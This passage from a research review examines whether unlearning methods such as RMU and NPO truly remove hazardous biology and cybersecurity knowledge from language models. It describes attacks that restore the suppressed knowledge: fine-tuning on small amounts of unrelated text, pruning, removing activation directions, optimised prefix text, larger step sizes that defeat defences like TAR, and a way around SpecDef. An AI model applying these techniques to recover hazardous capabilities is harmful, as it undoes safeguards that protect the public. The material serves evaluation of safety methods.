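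Pruning, another form of compression, deletes weights altogether. Łucki and colleagues searched for the weights most responsible for the drop in hazardous knowledge and removed them. For RMU they deleted 0.9% of the weights, and the score on WMDP biology rose from 29.9% to 54.0%. For NPO they deleted 2.0%, and it rose from 29.5% to 40.4%. They used hazardous text to decide which weights to delete, so the procedure used some outside information, but a choice of deletions seems unlikely to supply the answers to hundreds of biology questions.

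The same team also edited the models' internal activity while they answered questions. Removing one direction of activity at each layer brought the RMU model's score back to 64.7%, as good as the original's, and the NPO model's to 45.1%. In another test, the researchers searched by computer for text that would restore the answers when placed before any question. Text tuned on six questions raised the RMU model's score to 53.9%. The search needed access to the weights, but anyone who can question the model can use the text once it is found.

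### Fine-tuning on unrelated text

Fine-tuning can teach a model new facts as well as recover old ones, so Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned on material that does not contain the answers. They used ten examples from the retain set, which covers subjects such as general biology and does not overlap with the forget set. For comparison, they fine-tuned on five examples from the forget set, and they ran the same tests on a model trained in the ordinary way to refuse hazardous questions. The table gives the scores on WMDP biology, on which the original model scored 64.4%.

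| Protection | Before fine-tuning | After 10 unrelated examples | After 5 examples from the forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 62.4% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 47.4% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 57.3% |

Ten unrelated examples restored about 92% of the score lost to RMU, 80% of that lost to refusal training, and two-thirds of that lost to NPO. With 1,000 unrelated examples, all three models fully recovered. NPO therefore resisted small attacks somewhat better than refusal training, while RMU, the method designed for hazardous knowledge, resisted them worse.

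RMU's developers designed it for models that attackers can only query, and they reported that fine-tuning on the whole forget set restored the knowledge. Later work found that fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless text is enough to restore it.

Shengyuan Hu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Jogging the Memory of Unlearned LLMs through Targeted Relearning Attacks*. They found that fine-tuning on public medical articles could bring back hazardous biological knowledge, and that general information about the Harry Potter books could bring back memorised passages from them. Xiao and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on an unrelated task can also undo unlearning by accident, so a company that adapts an open-weight model for customer service might restore the hazardous knowledge without noticing.

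### Fine-tuning on some of the forgotten facts

Retraining a model on unrelated text is a weak test of unlearning if the method has hidden the target knowledge well. Retraining on text about the target topic is a stronger test, but it may teach the model the answers. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger found a way to run the stronger test without this problem.

They start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose the fact in question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If an unlearning method has removed the answer, the final weights should be no different, apart from chance variation in training, from those that would have resulted had the other year been correct. Let Y be the right answer, θ the trained weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete when

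I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for a large network, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack:

1. They collect facts that do not help anyone guess one another, and have the model unlearn all of them.
2. They divide the facts at random into five parts, give the attacker four (T) and hold back the fifth (V).
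3. The attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on T.
4. They test the model on V.

Training on T can undo a general tendency to withhold facts of this kind, but it cannot teach the model the facts in V. If the model then answers questions about V correctly, those facts were still in its weights.

The argument depends on V being impossible to guess from T, so Deeb and Roger built four sets of questions to meet this condition. The first asks for the years of major twentieth-century events, since knowing the date of one event helps little in guessing the date of another. For the second, they took WMDP questions and removed those that relied on the same pieces of information. For the third, they sorted the subjects of MMLU into ten groups with little in common and held back a whole group. The fourth, Random Birthdays, gives invented people randomly chosen years of birth, which can only be learned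 by seeing them.

As a control, they also took a model that had seen none of the invented birthdays, fine-tuned it on T and tested it on V. Its best score was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Since the 31.2% was the best of several runs on a test of 157 questions, luck could account for most of the difference.

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, a model with about eight billion weights, and gave the attacker 628 questions. Unlearning used plain statements of the facts, while the attack and the test used multiple-choice questions, so a model could not pass by losing the facts in one format only. The researchers tried gradient difference, RMU and a third method that trains the model on wrong answers. They concentrated on versions that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on the retain set, since a broken model would be useless to its developer. Their measure is

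Recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after the attack) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same attack)

For all three methods, the recovery rate was at least 88% on the three sets of facts that the model had learned in pretraining. Dividing by the original model's score after the same attack corrects for any benefit from practising the question format, but not for guessing, so the rate overstates how much information survived, although most of it did. For example, if the original model scored 65% and the unlearned one 57%, the recovery rate would be 88%, but the unlearned model would have kept (57 − 25)/(65 − 25), or 80%, of the original's performance above the 25% expected from guessing.

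To test whether protecting other abilities had limited the unlearning, Deeb and Roger ran RMU on the dates of events with less and less protection, until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%. The attack still recovered much of the held-out information. It also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that the method's developers released.

The results differed for the birthdays, which the model had learned in a short fine-tuning run just before unlearning. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%. If the original model answered nearly every question correctly, that would be close to the never-trained control, so these two methods may really have removed the birthdays. RMU again left most of them recoverable. TOFU also uses facts recently learned by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger warn that such tests may make unlearning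 look more robust than it would be for knowledge from pretraining.

They also checked whether the attack could find information they knew was hidden. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then ran unlearning on only the second half, so the birthdays remained in the first half. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the targeted birthdays from 98% to 35%, and the attack quickly raised it to 83%.

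A low score after this attack would not prove that the facts were erased. If a method hid each fact by a separate mechanism, exposing the facts in T would not help recover those in V. The design also needs many unrelated facts, so it can't test whether a model has lost a skill such as programming, whose parts depend on one another.

### Step sizes and the never-trained control

The result of a relearning attack also depends on how the attacker trains. The most important setting is the learning rate, or step size. If it is too small, the attacker stops training before the knowledge returns, and the defence looks better than it is.

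Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, compared ten earlier defences using five step sizes. They fine-tuned each model until it scored above 60% on WMDP biology or broke down, and counted the training steps. Every defence failed at some ordinary step size. The table shows selected results, with the score at the end of each run followed by the number of steps. TAR is a 2024 defence designed to resist fine-tuning. The developers of the filtered model had removed hazardous texts from its pretraining data.

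| Model | Score at the start | η = 0.000001 | η = 0.00001 | η = 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% (510) | 63.4% (30) | 65.1% (23) |
| NPO | 28.2% | 50.6% (510) | 61.6% (40) | 63.1% (46) |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% (510) | 63.8% (66) | 61.8% (66) |
| Filtered model | 40.8% | not tested | 47.6% (510) | 61.8% (126) |
| Unprotected Llama | 48.2% | 60.7% (93) | 62.9% (20) | 60.9% (10) |

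TAR's score hardly moved in 510 steps at the smallest step size, but it passed 60% after 66 steps when the step size was ten times as large. An evaluator who tried only the smallest step size would have concluded that TAR works.

The last two rows show why a relearning result needs a control model that was never trained on the hazardous material. The filtered model comes closest, because filtering kept most of that material out of its training, and it also passed 60% at the largest step size. The fine-tuning must therefore have taught it something, whether biology or the style of the questions. The unprotected model also improved, from 48.2% to more than 60%. Reaching 60% is therefore not in itself evidence that an unlearned model had kept its old knowledge.

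Relearning speed is better evidence. At the largest step size, the filtered model needed 126 steps, the RMU model 23 and the TAR model 66. Using the filtered model's steps as the time for first learning, Ebbinghaus's formula gives a saving of 82% for RMU and 48% for TAR. These figures are rough because the filtered model belongs to a different family and may learn at a different speed for reasons unrelated to biology. But the gap is large, and all the models to which Rosati and colleagues applied defences after training relearned at least about twice as fast as the filtered model learned.

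The filtered model started at 40.8% correct, well above the 25% expected from guessing. It could presumably answer some questions from general biology, or from material that the filter had missed. If so, an unlearned model that starts at 26% is performing worse than one that was never trained on the subject, and unlearning may have removed or suppressed some ordinary biology as well.

Slow relearning can mislead in the opposite direction, by making a damaged model look as if it had forgotten selectively. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports fixed-budget relearning attacks on models unlearned in many different ways. Three versions of Llama-3.1-8B had lost their general abilities along with the target knowledge, and regained at most about one percentage point on the forgotten material. Such damage can also be reversible. Under the attack, a version of Zephyr-7B badly damaged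 by gradient ascent rose from 26% to 55% on general questions and regained 17 points on questions about the forgotten material.

Among the models that still worked, those with the lowest WMDP scores before the attack tended to regain the most points. The RMU version of Zephyr-7B started near chance and regained 28 points. Ranking methods by their WMDP score right after unlearning would therefore put some of the least robust ones at the top.

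### Defences against relearning

Since 2024, researchers have designed many unlearning methods to survive fine-tuning, and outsiders have tested several of the earlier ones. RepNoise, which Rosati and others introduced in 2024, adds noise to a model's internal representation of harmful material. Deeb and Roger tried it with a wide range of training settings and recovered as much as they got by fine-tuning the original model. TAR's developers reported that it was vulnerable to a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute and adjusts only a small number of weights. In the sweep of step sizes, it also failed against ordinary fine-tuning. The same sweep covered a 2025 version of NPO that uses sharpness-aware minimisation, a training technique intended to make the result harder to disturb. This version passed 60% after 63 steps at the largest step size, compared with 46 steps for plain NPO.

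One of the stronger claims of 2026 is for minor component unlearning, a method from Xiao and colleagues which concentrates its changes in patterns of internal activity that fine-tuning is slow to reverse. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's design, fine-tuning on four-fifths of the forgotten facts and testing the model on the rest. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, the original Llama model scored 57.6%. RMU lowered the score to 28.7%, but fine-tuning raised it again to 54.6%. With the best version of the new method, the score was 25.9% after unlearning and 31.6% after fine-tuning, while the MMLU score hardly changed.

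If guessing gives 25%, the attack left the model with about a fifth of its original advantage over chance, compared with nine-tenths for RMU. But the best version combines three techniques, and much of the gain comes from an earlier one by Sondej and Yang (2025), which removes the most easily reversed part of each training step. Without the new technique, the combination still kept the score after the attack down to 37.2%. Adding minor component unlearning to plain RMU barely changed the score after the attack, from 54.6% to 53.9%. These results come from the method's developers, and the sweep by Rosati and colleagues was published three months earlier, so it isn't an independent check. A similar sweep would be a natural next test, given how well TAR did at the smallest step size.

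*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) presents a method called DareU and tests it by fine-tuning the unlearned model on the forgotten TOFU authors. The model relearned the material more slowly than models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO, but faster than a control model that had been retrained without those authors. Including that control makes the comparison more informative than most, and by that standard DareU leaves some of the knowledge in place.

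*BLADE* (2026) reports excellent results before the model is retrained. When a language model graded answers about two forgotten TOFU authors, BLADE scored 0.01 for forgetting and NPO scored 1.23, where lower is better. The researchers then fine-tuned the unlearned model on the forget set for one pass, and they acknowledge that both BLADE and its closest competitor did worse under this attack.

Developers usually choose the attacks in recovery tests before they know how a defence might fail, whereas a determined attacker would first study the defence for weak points. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), no standard benchmark tests unlearned models against attackers who have the weights and adapt to the defence. Published scores therefore can't guarantee that a method would withstand such an attacker.

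Rosati and colleagues developed SpecDef, a defence that makes fine-tuning itself break down. It greatly enlarges certain quantities inside a few layers and adds further layers that cancel the effect. The model gives practically the same answers as before, but a training step of any useful size now destabilises it. They applied SpecDef to a model that had already unlearned hazardous biology with another method. When the defence was strong enough, every attempt at relearning ruined the model, at all five step sizes they tried. Applying SpecDef to a model with 20 billion weights takes less than 15 seconds.

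SpecDef is designed to leave the model's behaviour unchanged. It erases nothing, so whatever the earlier unlearning failed to remove is still in the weights. The researchers recommend it against accidental misuse rather than skilled attackers, because they prove that anyone who understands the defence can spread the quantities it enlarges over extra layers until training works again. This makes the model larger, but the overhead grows only in proportion to the model's size. The proof covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing training.

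## Controlled comparisons of when and how often information was learned

In Deeb and Roger's recovery tests, two unlearning methods seemed to remove invented birthdays that a model had learned in a short fine-tuning run, while facts from pretraining mostly survived. The model had learned the birthdays more recently, but it had probably also seen them less often, and little else that it knew depended on them. Any of these differences could explain the result. To find out which ones matter, researchers have to change one and hold the others fixed.

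### The order of training

Yu and colleagues varied only the order in which models learned four datasets. They fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, on general instructions, TOFU's invented authors, mathematics problems, and 4,500 unsafe requests paired with refusals. They made four versions of each model, in which the refusals came first, second, third or last and the other datasets kept their order. Then they tried to unlearn the refusals with gradient ascent, NPO, and SimNPO, a variant of NPO that drops the comparison with the original model.

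Their forget score measures how far the average log-probability of "Sorry, I can not assist you" and 20 similar phrases falls after one pass of unlearning. Each point means the phrases became about 2.7 times less probable. The table gives the scores for gradient ascent.

| Model | Refusals first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.89 | 5.34 | 6.35 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.85 | 7.20 | 8.22 | 2.92 |
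| Llama 2 13B | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 5.33 | 10.08 | 8.14 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.12 | 1.37 | 2.70 | −0.86 |

All five models unlearned the refusals most slowly when they had learned them last. In the 8B Llama model, the score was 2.92 in that case and between 7.20 and 14.85 otherwise. Yu and colleagues call this the recency effect. It also appeared in all five models with NPO and in three of the five with SimNPO. The negative score for the largest Qwen model means that the phrases became more probable on average, perhaps because some of the target phrase's lost probability moved to the similar ones. The 13B and 14B models were unlearned with half the step size used for the others, so their low scores can't be compared with the rest.

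In the table, the dataset a model learned last stands out as difficult to remove. The results do not show the gradient that Ribot's law in reverse would predict, in which a model loses older datasets more easily. The 8B Llama model lost the refusals most easily when it had learned them first, but the 14B Qwen model lost them most easily when it had learned them third and hardly lost them at all when it had learned them first.

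The effect held up in several checks on the smaller models. In the 1.5B Qwen model, it appeared at every step size tested and with a different schedule for reducing the step size during training. In a Llama model, it appeared only at the larger step sizes. The starting probability of the refusals does not fully explain the effect, since some versions that began with nearly identical predictions soon diverged. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models had over-trained on the last dataset. The step size shrinks towards the end of each stage, which fits a model closely to its current data, and no later stage disturbs the fit to the last dataset.

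It is uncertain how far this applies to dangerous knowledge, because refusing is a behaviour rather than a fact. The models learned from thousands of examples to begin every answer to an unsafe request in the same way, whereas a synthesis route consists of many separate details. The researchers also measured only the probability of the output and did not try to recover the refusals afterwards, so a fast fall in probability could mean that the refusals were suppressed rather than erased.

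In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a 3B Llama model a refusal and two differently worded openings of a compliant answer for each of 40 unsafe requests. They tried all six orders of teaching these responses, then used gradient ascent to unlearn one of the compliant wordings. In four orders, only that wording became improbable, and the model could still comply using the other one. In the two orders where the model had learned the target wording first, both wordings became less likely than the refusal. With only one model and 40 requests, this is tentative evidence that training order can affect how widely forgetting spreads, as well as how fast it happens.

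### The theorem for linear models

Yu and colleagues' proof that order matters uses a much simpler setting, linear regression with more weights than training examples. One copy of the model learns dataset A and then B, while the other learns B and then A. Each stage penalises a copy for moving far from its previous weights, so the copies almost certainly finish with different weights. Gradient ascent then pushes both away from the right answers on the same forget set. If Δ₀ is the difference between their weights at the start, the difference after t steps is

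Δ_t = (I + M)^t Δ₀, where M = (2η/k)XᵀX

Here X contains the k inputs in the forget set, η is the step size and I is the identity matrix. In any direction that affects the predictions on the forget set, each step multiplies the difference by a number greater than one.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 1, and the copies answer 1.1 and 1.2. Gradient ascent on a squared error takes larger steps when the error is larger. If each step increases the errors by half, ten steps turn errors of 0.1 and 0.2 into about 5.8 and 11.5, and the gap between the copies grows from 0.1 to 5.8. Both copies have the same target, a model retrained without the forget set, so after enough steps at most one of them can be close to it. An algorithm that isn't given the order of training therefore cannot reach the target from both starting points.

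The theorem covers only methods that use the forget set alone. This excludes gradient difference and RMU, which also use retain data, as well as sharded training and certified unlearning. The theorem shows that order matters but not which order makes removal hardest, because the proof doesn't specify the stage at which the model learned the forget set. The evidence for the recency effect, in which information learned last is hardest to remove, comes entirely from the experiments.

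In those experiments, the side effects of unlearning also depended on when the models had learned the refusals. For the 13B Llama and 14B Qwen models, the change in mathematics scores after unlearning differed by as much as 20 percentage points depending on this timing. A developer who downloads a model without knowing how it was trained would have trouble predicting this damage.

### Fine-tuned and pretrained knowledge

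A year later, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, reported what looks like the opposite result. They used two models that accept pictures and text, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, which already recognised certain real people and landmarks from pretraining. They fine-tuned the models on invented people and landmarks, then applied NPO with the same settings to the real and the invented knowledge. Accuracy on the invented knowledge collapsed within the first pass through the data, while accuracy on the real knowledge declined much more slowly.

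The gap was smaller when the researchers averaged over eight methods, because some methods barely worked and others badly damaged the model. The comparison also relied on questions with pictures, which a model can fail without losing the facts. After RMU, the Qwen model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 89% to 2% when they showed a picture of the target, but only from 86% to 84% when they named the target. The model had lost the link between the picture and the name but kept nearly all the facts linked to the name.

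In *PULSE*, Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025) had earlier found a large difference in side effects when they tested three unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, on a 13B version of LLaVA. Unlearning invented people lowered the model's score on a general test of visual ability by at most about 10%, while unlearning real celebrities lowered it by more than 90%. But the two tests also differed in other ways. The researchers removed 50 invented people and 20 celebrities, and they mention using LoRA only for the invented people. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, which may limit the damage. The procedure alone can have a large effect. When the researchers removed the same 50 invented people in five batches of ten, the model lost almost all of its general ability.

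Chew and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for why pretrained knowledge should be costlier to remove. In the fine-tuned case, the developer can return to the weights from before fine-tuning, which never contained the target, and lose nothing that the original model knew. In the pretrained case, no such earlier model exists. Suppose the model's score on the target must fall by γ, and moving the weights by one unit can lower it by at most K. The weights then have to move a distance of at least γ/K. If moving them a distance d costs the other knowledge at least μd²/2 and can improve it by at most ε₀d, the net cost satisfies

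cost ≥ μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K

This is positive as long as ε₀ is small enough. The result depends heavily on the assumption behind μ, that every sizeable change in the weights, in any direction, harms other knowledge. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. Yu and colleagues' linear models have many directions that hardly affect predictions, and if a language model has similar ones, careful unlearning might use them. The fine-tuned half of the argument also has a practical weakness, because a developer who still has the old weights can go back to them instead of unlearning.

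### Two meanings of "recent"

The two results are compatible because they compare different things. Yu and colleagues compared fine-tuned knowledge only with other fine-tuned knowledge, and did not try to unlearn anything from pretraining. The model's refusals were hardest to remove when they were the last thing it had learned, and easier to remove after further training on mathematics or instructions. Chew and colleagues compared fine-tuned knowledge with pretrained knowledge. Their invented landmarks were recent in a different sense, because the model had learned them briefly and in isolation.

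A real landmark such as the Eiffel Tower appears in many texts and pictures, alongside Paris, France and much else, while an invented one appears in only a few examples from one short training run. Chew and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the real landmark's entanglement with other knowledge, but repetition alone could also explain it. Both teams trained with LoRA, and Chew and colleagues caution that knowledge added by changing all the weights might behave differently.

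Training order and depth of learning could therefore have separate effects. A fact learned last might be harder to remove than the same fact learned earlier in fine-tuning, but easier to remove than one that appeared thousands of times in pretraining. Researchers could test this by inserting the same invented facts, equally often, into either pretraining or a later stage, and then unlearning them with the same method.

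### How often a model saw the information

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) tested repetition more directly in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 10,000 invented people, with details such as birthday, university and employer. One group of people appeared ten times as often as the others, in varied wording. They also trained the models to answer questions, but only about a separate half of the people. By the end of training, the models answered about 80% of questions correctly for both the frequent and the infrequent group, so the two groups were at a similar level before unlearning.

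The researchers then trained the models to forget one kind of detail, using only questions and answers. They tested the models with questions and by giving them the beginning of a biography to complete. When they used gradient ascent to remove employers from the smallest model, with 20 million weights, its score on questions fell below 20% for both groups, and frequency made no difference to that score. When the model completed biographies, however, its score for the frequent group stayed about 20 percentage points higher than for the other group.

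A test that only asked questions would therefore have missed more of the surviving information about people who appeared often in the training data. Results were similar for other details, other model sizes and SimNPO. The gap between questions and biographies widened in larger models, which means that unlearning suppressed the answers more but left more of the underlying text intact. Training the models to answer "I don't know" was the exception. It came close to pure suppression, leaving biography completion above 98% for both groups, so there was almost no loss for frequency to affect.

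Krishnan and colleagues found a similar pattern in OLMo-7B, a much larger model whose pretraining text is public. They chose facts about capital cities, book authors and a mixture of other subjects, and counted how often the two names in each fact appeared close together in that text. The typical frequent fact appeared at least 100 times as often as the typical rare one. They then made the model unlearn either 100 frequent facts or 100 rare ones. The rare facts were easier to remove for the same amount of damage to the model's other abilities. Even when the model stopped giving frequent facts in its answers, it still scored above 99% when judging them true or false.

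The GPT-2 experiment is better evidence than the OLMo results that repetition itself causes the difficulty, because the biographies were invented and the researchers decided how often each one appeared. The OLMo results involve real capitals, whose frequency the researchers could not control. A model has seen the name Paris more often than the name of a small island state's capital, but it has also learned more about Paris, and the OLMo results cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

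Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tried to predict which texts would be hard to remove. Their starting point was a pattern like Ribot's law, and their equivalent of a brain injury is a small random change δ to the weights. If P_t(θ) is the log-probability of the t-th word of a text, their measure is

MRD = |E_δ[Σ_t (P_t(θ) − P_t(θ + δ)) / P_t(θ)]|

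where E_δ is the average over many random changes. A low value means that the text's probability hardly moves, which they take as a sign that it will be hard to unlearn. They report that frequent texts, and texts with strong ties to others, tend to be the hard ones. They also found that the choice of texts could reverse the ranking of two unlearning methods: NPO usually preserved the model's other abilities better than gradient difference, but for some texts it did worse.

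### The time of learning in pretraining

Fine-tuning experiments cover only the last part of a model's training. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to pretraining with Hubble, a family of open models. They inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions into ordinary web text, and chose at random how often each item appeared, from never to 256 times. They also trained standard models without the insertions, and these can serve as controls.

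Six of the models, each with a billion weights, differ in when the insertions appeared in the training data. In two models they appeared only in the first or second half of training, and in four they appeared only in a single quarter. When the insertions came in the first quarter, the finished model showed no memory of them. When they came in the last quarter, it retained more than a model trained with insertions throughout. Copies saved earlier in training showed that memory of the early material had faded once the insertions stopped.

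Earlier studies had suggested the same. Wei and colleagues write that Jagielski and colleagues (2023) and Chang and colleagues (2024) described how models forget training examples that do not come up again, and that More and colleagues (2025) found text from the end of training easier to extract. Hubble added random assignment and a wider range of material.

Nobody tried to remove the early text, so its fading is not the same as unlearning. It is also unclear whether the text was gone. Wei and colleagues say their tests set a lower limit on what a model has memorised, and O'Neill and colleagues' small model kept much of its gain in probability on facts it could no longer answer questions about. Researchers could look for a remaining trace of the text by running a savings test on the first-quarter model, with a standard model as the control.

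Repetition also mattered in Hubble. Wei and colleagues tested whether an investigator could tell inserted passages from similar ones the model had never seen. They used the largest model, with 8 billion weights, and passages from little-known books. Given one passage of each kind, the best of four tests would pick out the inserted one about 55% of the time if the model had seen it once, compared with 50% for guessing. This rose to 81% for passages seen 16 times and almost 100% for those seen 64 times. The same number of repetitions left a weaker memory in models trained on five times as much text, so memory depends partly on the information's share of the training text.

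Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive text early in training and diluting it with more data. This could work for a particular document, such as a file of personal details. For a topic such as hazardous biology, it has the same problem as sharded training, because any related documents that appear later in training would refresh the knowledge.

Hubble could also be used to test whether early or late material is harder to remove deliberately, but Wei and colleagues did not run that comparison. They tried RMU and two other unlearning methods only on the largest model, and only on passages and biographies it had seen 256 times. None of the methods removed the chosen half without also weakening the model's memory of the other half.

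The table sets the comparisons side by side.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What was harder to remove | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Position of refusals among four fine-tuning stages | Refusals learned last | Llama and Qwen, 1B to 14B |
| Chew and colleagues | Fine-tuned or pretrained knowledge | Pretrained knowledge | LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B |
| Kawakami and colleagues | Fine-tuned or pretrained knowledge | Pretrained knowledge, judged by the damage to other abilities | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
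| Krishnan and colleagues | Number of times an invented biography appeared | Biographies that appeared ten times as often | GPT-2, 20M to 210M |
| Krishnan and colleagues | Frequency of real facts in pretraining | Frequent facts | OLMo-7B |
| Wei and colleagues | Part of pretraining in which text appeared | No removal attempted; the model remembered late text best | Hubble 1B |

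## Controlled comparisons of how closely information is tied to other knowledge

### Two overlapping facts

A model may retain information about the Eiffel Tower because the name appeared often in its training data, or because that information is connected to much else the model has learned. A small calculation shows how connections alone could make information hard to remove without side effects.

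Take a linear model, which has a single list of weights, w. Each question is also a list of numbers. To answer it, the model multiplies each weight by the matching number in the question and adds up the results. Let the vectors a and b stand for facts A and B, each with length 1 and with an angle t between them. Their overlap is cos t, which is 0 for unrelated facts and 1 for facts that the model cannot tell apart. The smallest change in the weights that lowers the output on A by 1 is to subtract a from w. This also changes the output on B by

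−a·b = −cos t

With an overlap of 0.8, B therefore loses 0.8. To keep B fixed, the change in the weights must be at a right angle to b. The shortest change that does this and still lowers A by 1 is

Δw = −(a − b cos t)/sin²t

The length of this change is 1/sin t, which is about 1.67 at an overlap of 0.8 and 7.1 at 0.99. No such change exists at an overlap of 1.

A longer change can do more damage to unprotected facts. The output on such a fact can move by as much as the length of Δw, so at an overlap of 0.99 it could, in the worst case, change seven times as much as the target. Each protected fact also rules out some directions for the change. Once the protected facts span the whole space, meaning that every possible vector is a mixture of their vectors, no free direction remains and any change to A alters at least one of them.

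This is only an illustration. In a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, the vectors for A and B come from the network's own weights, so unlearning can move them apart or together. Experiments are needed to show whether overlap is similarly harmful in a transformer.

### Varying the overlap in real networks

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, tested the idea in image classifiers. They scored how entangled the forget and retain sets were by comparing the spread of each set in the network's internal activity with the distance between the sets' averages. A high score means the two sets largely overlap. They assembled forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high scores, then compared each unlearned classifier with one retrained without those images. Every method did worse on the highly entangled sets.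 Methods that teach the network wrong labels did especially badly, perhaps because teaching a wrong label for one image also leads the network to mislabel similar images in the retain set.

However, the forget sets contained different images, which may have differed in more than their entanglement. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, avoided this problem by keeping the data and the unlearning methods the same and varying only the model. They trained six language models with 254 million weights each on English Wikipedia, where biology articles make up about 3.7% of the text. They let biology articles change only a small reserved group of weights for part of the training, ranging from none of it in the first model to all of it in the sixth. The longer this restriction lasted, the further biology was from other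 subjects in the model's internal activity, by three different measures.

The researchers then used three methods to make each model unlearn biology: RMU, a version of gradient difference, and weight divergence regularisation, which trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their starting values. They compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which makes each word of a biology text about a third less probable on average. With RMU and gradient difference, the ordinary model suffered about four times as much damage on other subjects as the most disentangled models. With weight divergence regularisation it suffered 1.3 times as much, and the error ranges overlapped.

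Unlearning damaged knowledge of medicine, chemistry and earth science more than knowledge of subjects further from biology. The retain set left out these neighbouring subjects, so nothing in the unlearning process protected them. With gradient difference, the damage to them was again about four times as large in the ordinary model. With RMU, the researchers found no clear order, but RMU did so little damage to any model that differences would be hard to detect.

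This is the most direct evidence that entanglement causes collateral damage. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed other properties of the models too. One may be where the knowledge was stored, since the reserved weights also gathered biology in one place. Suppressing less entangled biology did less collateral damage, but they measured only how well the models predicted text and ran no relearning test, so we don't know whether it was also easier to erase.

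### Facts that share a passage

The way a text presents facts can entangle them. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) fine-tuned three models on 862 facts about 100 invented people. In one version of the training text, each fact had its own sentence. In another, the facts about each person were combined in a passage. One passage, for example, included Richard Perry's job as an airline pilot and the names of his spouse and children. The researchers then tried to remove 100 facts chosen at random, so a typical passage contained both facts to delete and facts to keep.

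During unlearning, they tracked how much of the target knowledge and of the other knowledge the model retained. Their score is 1 if all the target knowledge disappears before any other knowledge does, and 0.5 if both disappear at the same rate. Gradient ascent scored between 0.45 and 0.54 on the woven passages, so it was hardly selective.

The researchers next wrote passages that listed the same facts in separate sentences. This raised the scores for gradient ascent by 0.10 to 0.14. Choosing whole people to forget, rather than scattered facts, also raised them by 0.04 to 0.13. The first comparison is better controlled because only the writing changed, not the facts or their grouping. Even so, a score of about 0.6 is far from clean removal.

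Unlearning also became more selective when the models had learned each fact in several wordings. In 44 of 48 comparisons, it was at least as selective in these models as in models that had seen one wording. This result is compatible with Krishnan and colleagues' finding that biographies repeated in varied wording were harder to remove, because the newer experiment also used several wordings for the retained facts, and its score measures selectivity rather than how much of the target survives.

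Wu and colleagues suggest rewriting training texts to separate information that is likely to be targeted for erasure from the rest. They tested this only in fine-tuning. For hazardous knowledge, a developer would have to rewrite the texts before pretraining, but scientific papers and textbooks usually discuss dangerous details alongside the ordinary science that explains them.

### Connections among the target facts

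When connected facts are all in the forget set, their connections might make them easier to remove together. In the linear model, if A and B are both targets and have an overlap of 0.8, a step that lowers A by 1 also lowers B by 0.8.

Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, found some support for this. They asked four models 1,200 questions about Harry Potter and another 1,200 about United States senators of 2000–2010. To score a question's entanglement, they mapped which names occur together in the source texts and picked out a few central ones. The score is

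Σ freq(n) × 0.85^hops(n)

where freq(n) is how often the question mentions the name n, and hops(n) is the number of links from n to the nearest central name. A question scores highly if it mentions many well-connected names.

Before unlearning, the models answered high-scoring questions correctly more often, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. The correlations weakened to between 0.16 and 0.33 after Who's Harry Potter, a 2023 method that trains a model to give generic answers instead of the real ones. After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs, they turned negative for every model and both subjects, between −0.14 and −0.25. The researchers conclude that the first method suppresses the answers but leaves the underlying connections intact, while gradient ascent repeatedly damages the weights that connected facts share.

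To test whether entanglement was the cause, the researchers rewrote questions to name more or fewer connected people and things, for example by replacing a pronoun with a character's name. Rewriting low-scoring questions to raise their entanglement scores increased correct answers from 11% to 69% after unlearning with Who's Harry Potter, but reduced them from 13% to 4% after unlearning with gradient ascent. Both changes are in the direction the correlations predict. However, rewriting a question doesn't change how the fact is connected inside the model, and a question with more names may simply give better hints.

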